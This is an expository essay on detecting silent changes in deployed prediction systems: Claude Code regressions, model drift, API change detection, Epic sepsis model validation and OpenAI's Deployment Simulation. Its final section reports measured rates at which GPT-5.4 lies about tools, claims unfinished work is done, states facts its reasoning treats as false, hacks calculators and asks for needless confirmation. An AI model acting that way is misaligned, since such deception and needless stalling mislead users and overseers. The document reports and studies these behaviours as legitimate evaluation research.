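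On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change to make it cheaper to resume idle Claude Code sessions. After a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once and then go back to keeping the full record. Instead, it kept deleting old reasoning on every turn.

Suppose a conversation contains ten blocks of reasoning before the break and gains one per turn. Five turns later, the intended design would have kept blocks ten to fifteen, but the faulty one kept only the fifteenth. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the faulty design deleted even the reasoning behind the current work. The model continued without a record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast.

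The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it on April 10. When they later gave the faulty code to Anthropic's automated reviewer, it found the bug running on Opus 4.7 with all the relevant code repositories, but missed it running on Opus 4.6.

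Anthropic called long-idle sessions a corner case. In a blog post about the report, the developer Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open at that moment and estimated spending more time in them than in fresh ones. This is one heavy user's experience, so it doesn't show how common such sessions are overall. But a typical benchmark run starts a fresh session and finishes without an hour's break, so it never reaches the faulty code, however many tasks it includes.

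### Length limits in the system prompt

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for it, Anthropic added a system prompt line limiting text to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final reply, unless the task needed more detail. After several weeks of internal testing showed no decline on the evaluations it ran, Anthropic shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

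Engineers were by then investigating the complaints. They removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. The line that set the limits caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20. Anthropic does not say how the limits hurt performance, except that they acted in combination with other changes to the prompt. The model may use the text between tool calls to plan and check its work. If so, limiting that text also limits its planning.

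Rerunning the original suite would probably have missed the harm, because the suite probably lacked the kind of task that the limits affected. A broader suite would cover such tasks, but its results need more careful reading. If a team averages ten evaluations and one of them falls by 3 points, the average falls by only 0.3, which is easy to mistake for noise. If the team instead reads 20 evaluations separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one false alarm on average even when nothing has changed.

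Chance is a less likely explanation because the results for the two models agree. If the same assumptions hold and the errors are independent, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the 20 evaluations would raise a false alarm for both models. But Anthropic does not give the number of evaluations or runs, or say whether 3% means percentage points, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

### Why three changes looked like one decline

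| Change | In force | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left on the default |
| Reasoning deleted at every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those idle for over an hour |
| Length limits | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with the new system prompt |

A user who had set the effort to high and never took a long break would have noticed nothing until April 16, while one who left sessions open overnight would have seen a decline from March 26 that the return to high effort on April 7 would not have fixed. Users therefore reported different symptoms that began on different dates. Anthropic started investigating the complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

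Averages hide such changes too. If group k makes up a share w_k of all sessions and its success rate changes by δ_k, the overall change is

Δ = Σ w_k δ_k.

Suppose a bug affects 10% of sessions and lowers their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls by only 2 points. A chart that split sessions by idle time would show the full 20-point drop, but someone would first have to think of splitting them that way.

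Logs can reveal a change in behaviour even when nobody has labelled the outcomes. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Those symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found, although its report does not confirm every claim in the audit. Because the changes overlapped, the logs alone could not show which one was responsible.

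Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money. The company told Fortune (2026) that computing capacity was a constraint across the industry, but that the problems in Claude Code had specific technical causes. Both explanations could be true, because all three changes were meant to reduce the amount of text the model processed or produced, which would have saved computation as well as users' time.

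### The promised remedies

Anthropic said that it would make these changes:

- More of its staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code instead of a version for testing new features.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad suite of evaluations for each model, and engineers will keep measuring the effect of individual lines.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and changes intended for one model will apply only to that model.
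- Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a "soak period" (a stretch of observation before wider release), broader evaluations and a gradual rollout.
- The automated code reviewer will see more repositories, and customers will get the improved version.
- A dedicated account on X and threads on GitHub will explain product decisions in more depth.

The rules for prompts directly address the length limits. Moving staff to the public build would do less to catch the bug that deleted reasoning, because the display change hid that bug in most public command-line sessions too. A more direct test would leave a session idle for an hour, resume it and inspect the next several requests, repeating this for each combination of experimental settings. The list doesn't include a promise to tell users whenever the system prompt changes. A commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked for this because Anthropic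 had published benchmark results obtained with an older prompt.

### The serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic had published a similar account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), seven months earlier. The faults it describes were in the systems that run the model, so they also affected customers who used the API.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more, reaching 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a string of poor replies while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted.

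On August 25, a faulty configuration change on TPUs, Google's AI chips, began to give high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The remaining fault involved the step that chooses the next token. A model scores every possible token, and the serving code picks from those near the top. Anthropic's code used a 16-bit number format, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. In the 16-bit format, scores of 10.01 and 10.03 both round to 10.00. Two steps could therefore rank different tokens first, and the code sometimes dropped the best token.

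Anthropic had added a workaround for this in December 2024. In late August 2025, engineers corrected the number formats and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been masking a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the highest scores, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

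Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and deployed to a small group. These checks missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent that produces a wrong token may take one extra step and still reach the correct answer. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, credits detailed user reports with helping the company isolate the bugs.

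Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation on its production systems and better debugging tools. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who noticed an apparent absence of unit tests and objected that the remedies simply relied more on evaluations. A unit test that compared the approximate method with an exact one might have found the last bug with far less effort than a benchmark. But the test could also have missed the bug, because it depended on which operations ran before and after.

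Evaluations that call the API directly can catch serving faults like these, but they would have missed the faults of March and April 2026, which were in Claude Code. Running the same tasks through both the API and the finished product would cover both layers and help show which one had changed.

### New behaviour behind an old name

Sometimes a model's weights change while its name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the automatic judge could not run. With the non-code text removed, the share rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

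GPT-4 became 42 points worse for a program that executed its replies directly and 18 points better for one that stripped the formatting first. A format change can also produce a false improvement. In a question-answering agent built with the LangChain software, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8%. The March version could find a correct answer and still fail because LangChain could not parse its reply.

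The study's most famous result was a fall from 84% to 51% in GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, AI as Normal Technology's reply to the first version of the study, distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour, which fine-tuning can change without removing the capability. It criticised the study for counting formatted code as a failure and for testing only prime numbers. The critics tested 500 composite numbers and concluded that both versions of the model were guessing, because the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite".

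The later version of the study, which gives the 84% figure, used equal numbers of primes and composites, so a model that always answered "prime" would score only 50%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The critics left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March model could apparently recognise composites with small factors, and the June model called almost everything composite. The model's behaviour had changed, but the test is weak evidence that it had lost an ability to check for primes.

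### Detecting a silent change from outside

OpenAI offered dated snapshots of its models, but *AI as Normal Technology* pointed out that the company kept them for only a few months. The serving code can also change while the snapshot stays the same. Customers who cannot inspect the model or the code can send the same short request repeatedly and test whether the distribution of replies has changed.

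Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They recorded the log probabilities of the likeliest first tokens in the reply. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring windows of 24 requests:

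S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i(1) − ā_i(2)|,

where ā_i(1) and ā_i(2) are token i's average log probability in the two windows and n is the number of tokens. They reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

In more than four months of monitoring, researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details, so most of the causes are unknown. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The main obstacle is access to log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

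A newer method needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens tie for first place. If the gap between the two scores is g and the temperature is T, the probability of the first token is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

With an exact tie, g is 0 and P is 0.5 at any temperature above zero. If a tiny change to the model raises g to 0.01, P rises to 0.5025 at temperature 1, which nobody would notice, but to 0.99995 at temperature 0.001. At very low temperatures, a slight change therefore turns an even mix of two replies into the same reply nearly every time. Limited numerical precision makes exact ties common enough to find, though they would otherwise be very rare.

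The researchers send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one reply. They send each chosen prompt 50 times to collect reference replies. To check for a change, they then send five of these prompts three times each. They need several prompts because, even if the model has not changed, three replies to a prompt with two equally likely replies will all agree one time in four. This will happen for all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

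On 53 endpoints checked daily for 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. In tests on deliberately altered models, the method was about as accurate as the best earlier text-only method and cost roughly a thirtieth as much. The method does not show what changed or whether the product got better or worse.

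It is also poorly suited to detecting faults that affect few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, as in August 2025, a check of 15 independent requests has an 11% chance of including a misrouted one, and one odd reply would probably not raise an alarm.

Longer replies can reveal changes that the first token does not. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features such as word count and the share of long words in two samples of text, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A new limit on reply length could clearly change the word counts even if every reply began as before. The developer has to use the same prompts for both samples, because a change in customers' questions can also make the answers shorter.

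## Changes in the population: clinical prediction models

Hospital risk models provide the best-documented long histories of distribution shift. A hospital may run the same model on every patient for years, and its records usually show whether each patient later got worse, recovered or died. Chat assistants and coding agents seldom leave such a record, because providers replace them every few months and often nobody learns whether an answer was right.

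Hundreds of hospitals use ready-made prediction models from Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software has about 41% of the US inpatient market, so the same model can be tested in many places. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found 22 external tests of these models, covering more than 2.3 million patients.

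### Three measures that can move apart

A clinical prediction model scores each patient's risk of an event such as sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Researchers judge these scores by discrimination, calibration and positive predictive value.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a patient who has the event gets a higher score than a patient who does not. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every patient's predicted risk would not change the AUROC.

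Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event. Researchers often summarise calibration by fitting a line on the log-odds scale:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b · log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the predicted risk and q the observed frequency. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that patients differ less in risk than the model's predictions imply.

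Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are right. It depends on sensitivity (the share of patients with the event whom the model flags), on specificity (the share of patients without the event whom it leaves alone) and on the base rate π, which is how common the event is:

PPV = sensitivity · π / [sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)].

Suppose a sepsis model has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.96. At a hospital where 1.8% of patients develop sepsis, out of every 1,000 patients the model flags about 11 of the 18 with sepsis and 39 of the 982 without it. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alerts that are correct, is therefore about 22%. At a hospital where 6.4% develop sepsis, it flags about 38 of the 64 with sepsis and 37 of the 936 without it, so its PPV is about 51%. The difference comes entirely from label shift, in this case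 the difference in how common sepsis is, because the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals.

The same arithmetic can make a test set misleading. If half of the patients in the test set had sepsis, this model's PPV would be 94%. Developers often add extra cases of a rare disease to a test set. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) warn in *High Time for Pathology AI* that predictive values from such sets may not apply to routine practice.

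### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic built version 1 from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own institution from 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the threshold they tested, it flagged nearly one patient in five but caught only a third of those with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

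The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to two choices that Epic made in developing the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, even though billing practices differ between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded any score produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

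Epic's figure was therefore never valid for the decision hospitals based on it. A hospital buys a sepsis alert to learn about cases its doctors have not yet noticed, but Epic had measured how well the model predicted cases that doctors had recognised. In the notation V(M, H, D, G), the largest known difference was in the grading rule G. The model's accuracy may also have declined over time, since the Michigan patients came three to six years after those in Epic's data, but the problems of definition and timing existed from the start.

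Other hospitals got similar results. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies at 11 sites and got an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Nine of the sites came from one study of patients admitted between 2020 and 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, perhaps because sepsis is harder to recognise in someone who is already very ill. By contrast, Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, did almost as well as in Epic's own tests, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 against 0.80.

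An alert can also be correct but come too late. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied version 1 in two Houston emergency departments that had adopted it in December 2022, after the Michigan results. Over the hospital stay, 31.4% of patients with an alert had sepsis, but only 7.6% developed it within six hours after the alert, the window Epic recommends. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

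### More alerts in spring 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients within a few weeks, while version 1 stayed the same. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a typical day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it.

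Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. This explains only part of the rise. The number of patients fell by 35%, so even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to about 14%. The daily number of alerts also grew by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

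The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. This is still a clear case of expiry, because the threshold no longer produced a tolerable number of alerts. Even correct alerts could be less useful than before, since many hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert for bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is viral.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and replaced it in 2022 with a different kind of model, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting when each system put it into use. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at which the model detected 60% of each site's sepsis cases.

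| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that threshold | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, so this time its figure was a fair guide to how well the model would rank patients. But a hospital could not use that figure to choose an alert threshold. The threshold for catching 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four sites, even though all of them had fine-tuned the model. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases than expected.

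The sepsis rates in the base-rate example came from MetroHealth (1.8%) and Oregon (6.4%). If the base rate were the only difference, Oregon's PPV would be about 51%. It was 26%, because specificity there was only 0.88. The Oregon patients came from an academic referral hospital, where many patients without sepsis are seriously ill and probably resemble those who have it. More of Oregon's cases also began after the patient had left the emergency department, and these are harder to predict. The distribution of inputs for each outcome therefore differed too, so this was not pure label shift. A hospital can't work out its own PPV by combining its sepsis rate with another hospital's sensitivity and specificity.

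The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis before version 2 could give them a reliable score, which in a patient's first hour requires a blood count. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%.

Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 0.07 and 0.14. Yet more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, by Epic's count, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2. Version 1's AUROC of 0.84 at one site suggests that it may work adequately for some of the organisations still using it, but they would need to test it on their own patients to find out.

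Most of these figures count each patient once, but staff respond to alerts one at a time. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues compared the two ways of counting on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). With one result per patient, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. When they checked every hour whether a high score preceded sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%.

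The one-result method favors the model because it uses the outcome to choose which scores to count. For a patient who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Many hospitals also silence repeat alerts for some time after each alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often suppressed a later correct one. The hospitals near Boston used the general version of the model without fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned version might do better.

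### Four systems followed after deployment

Comparing hospitals shows whether a score is valid elsewhere, but researchers have to follow an unchanged model in one place to see whether its score stays valid over time. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered their parameters, inputs or thresholds. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

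The table gives each system's results before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that. Label delay is the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was correct.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Label delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration in hospital | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
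| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D: poor outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration failed before discrimination. The evidence is strong for systems A and B. In their first six months, AUROC fell by only 0.01, within the margin of error, while the calibration slope fell by well more than the margin of error. System C followed the same pattern less clearly. System D is an exception, because its AUROC dropped by 0.03 early on and its later loss of discrimination was the largest of the four.

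Calibration can fail before discrimination because a model's risk estimates can drift while it still ranks patients correctly. System A ended with a calibration slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If both numbers come from the same fitted line, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an observed risk of about 41%, and a predicted 5% to about 8%. Staff using a fixed threshold would have treated some patients too readily and underestimated the risk to others. A team that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed little for months.

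The most likely causes were in the hospital's routines. Workflow-induced shift is a change in a model's inputs caused by how staff and software record data, rather than by the patients. For example, if nurses start entering vital signs an hour later, the model must score patients on older readings or none. Kopanitsa measured the share of expected inputs that were missing when the model made its prediction, and how late the data arrived. More missing inputs were associated with worse calibration in all four systems, with standardised coefficients between −0.21 and −0.42. For changes in patients' demographics, the coefficients were between −0.03 and −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

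The gaps in systems A and B followed a pattern, with recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes missing most often. This resembles training-serving skew, except that the raw records were incomplete.

Missing and late data are useful warnings because a hospital can count them without waiting for outcomes. In Kopanitsa's data, they increased before or at the same time as calibration worsened. Early warning is valuable because labels arrive late. If system C went wrong on 1 January, the hospital might not have confirmed diagnoses for all of January's patients until late March. Statistical shift detectors can use the same kind of signal, but a rise in missing data does not show how much accuracy has fallen, so the hospital still has to check the outcomes when they arrive.

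A hospital can also shorten the wait by tracking an earlier outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts 30-day survival, which the hospital could check against survival at five days. A sudden drop in the five-day result would suggest a problem, but the check could miss a change that affects only later deaths.

All of Kopanitsa's evidence comes from one organisation, whose routines may have changed more or less than those elsewhere. The systems are anonymous, so outsiders cannot compare the results with other tests of the same products. The study is also observational, so some other change, such as a busier hospital, may have caused both the missing data and the poor calibration. These explanations are hard to separate with at most 24 months of data per system, although the analysis of all four systems together allowed for a general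 trend over time.

### Old models on new patients

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained models on a Boston hospital's intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on records from 2017 to 2019. The models used data available four hours after admission to predict death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator.

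The model's age affected some predictions much more than others. The largest loss was for sepsis, where the old model's AUROC on the recent patients was 0.090 lower than that of a model trained on patients from those recent years. The effect was smaller for deaths and ventilation. Guo and colleagues used the sepsis results to work out what would happen to 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors acted on any predicted risk above 10%.

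| Training data | Patients tested | Sepsis cases missed (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The old model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its original test suggested. Retraining it on all the data up to 2016 recovered part of the lost performance. The researchers also tried training methods designed to find relations that hold across years, but these did no better overall than ordinary training on the same data. The records are dated only in three-year groups, so the study can't show how quickly the old model declined or when a hospital should have retrained it.

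A broader claim is that nearly all models decay. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets and found that performance degraded over time in 91% of the 128 pairs. For each pair, they simulated 20,000 deployments, training the model on one year of data and testing it at a random later date.

The 91% is easy to overinterpret. The datasets covered weather, flight delays, share prices and waiting times at hospital clinics, so none of the models predicted a patient's illness, and none was in real use. The 128 pairs are also not independent, because each dataset appears four times and they come from only four fields. The percentage also doesn't measure how large the declines were. Some models stayed accurate for years, and on one dataset a neural network began to fail after about a year while a simple linear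 model remained stable. A model's age is therefore a reason to retest it, but not enough to conclude that it has failed.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

The old intensive-care models never influenced anyone's treatment, so their errors reflect only changes in patients, care and records. A model in use is harder to judge because, if it warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors prevent the deterioration, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that this problem affects risk models in general, because developers fit them to data from a time when no model was prompting treatment.

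In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. Once the model is in use, doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 60 cases.

| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If doctors act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
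| PPV | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Sensitivity | 60/100 = 0.60 | 30/70 = 0.43 |

The model makes the same predictions in both columns, and its use has prevented 30 cases, but it would appear in a routine audit to have become much worse. If the hospital then retrained it on the new records, the model would learn that such patients are at lower risk and might stop flagging them.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated the problem by simulating extra treatments in the data of a published hospital model. The more often doctors responded to its alerts, and the better the treatment worked, the lower its measured AUROC became. They propose to correct for this by estimating how much the model has changed the overall rate of the event. If P(event) is the observed rate, the change is

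C = P(event) − P(event without the model),

and the corrected value is

PPV = P(event | alert) − C / P(alert).

In the example, C is 0.07 − 0.10 = −0.03, and 0.15 + 0.03/0.20 gives back the original 0.30.

Nobody observes what the rate would be without the model. Ansari and colleagues estimate C from the effect of the treatment and from how many patients received it before and after the model arrived. Their method requires data on everything that influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates, and no test can confirm that the data are complete. The method recovered the true values in their simulations, where these conditions held. It also assumes one prediction per patient, so it would not work for the Epic Sepsis Model, which produces a new score every 15 minutes.

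A more direct approach would hide the predictions for a random group of patients and judge the model on those patients. This raises an ethical problem once doctors rely on the model, because patients in that group might receive worse care. The problem does not arise before launch. The hospitals near Boston ran version 2 without showing its scores to staff, so its alerts could not have affected the outcomes that Tuttle and colleagues used to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* instead recommends models that predict what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. Such models can allow for the effect of treatment, but they need either randomised trials or careful correction for differences between treated and untreated patients.

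Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other signs, doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition. The researchers think this had little effect on their results, because sepsis rates did not change after version 2 arrived and because version 1 had already been sending alerts.

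The same uncertainty affects Kopanitsa's results, since some of the decline in systems A and B may reflect successful treatment. System A predicts transfer to intensive care. An early warning might prevent a transfer by prompting treatment on the ward, or cause one by leading doctors to move the patient sooner, so the bias could be in either direction.

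## Forecasting production behaviour from recent traffic

The hospitals near Boston tested a sepsis model on current patients without showing anyone its scores. The developer of a chat assistant can similarly give an unreleased model recent conversations without showing users its replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced such a method, Deployment Simulation, which forecasts how often a new model will misbehave, for example by inventing web search results or producing banned sexual content.

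### The procedure

Suppose that model Y is in production and the company plans to replace it with model X. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message, and delete Y's reply and everything after it.
2. Have X write the next reply, in an environment as close to production as possible.
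3. Run an automated audit of X's replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, write a grading prompt for each, and freeze the prompts.
5. Count the share of X's replies that each grader flags. This share is the forecast.
6. If the company releases X, run the same graders on X's real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

Let r(X → Y) be the rate at which X misbehaves in conversations taken from Y, and r(X) its rate in production. The forecast relies on the assumption that r(X → Y) ≈ r(X). In the notation V(M, H, D, G), G is fixed because the graders are frozen. Apart from sampling noise, the forecast can then be wrong because the simulated environment differs from production (H) or because users' conversations have changed (D). A faulty grader would distort both the forecast and the later check, so comparing them would not reveal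 the fault.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so neither the forecasts nor the checks cover those uses.

### The test on GPT-5.4

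The main test covered 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The researchers registered forecasts before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and revised the forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

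Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each rate would be the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2. The other used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Because the prompts are deliberately difficult, the researchers used data from three earlier models to convert the results into production rates.

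The simulation did best at forecasting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases and the nine kinds of content that Challenging Prompts covers, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts for seven (54%). Three of the six that Challenging Prompts got wrong were for extremism, where its prompts produced no violations from any model and so could not show a change. Of the 10 changes outside extremism, the simulation got nine right and Challenging Prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine, so neither was much better than guessing.

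The forecasts of the rates themselves were mixed. The table gives some of the best and worst, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
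| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation did not significantly beat the assumption that nothing would change. The researchers scored each forecast p against the observed rate q with

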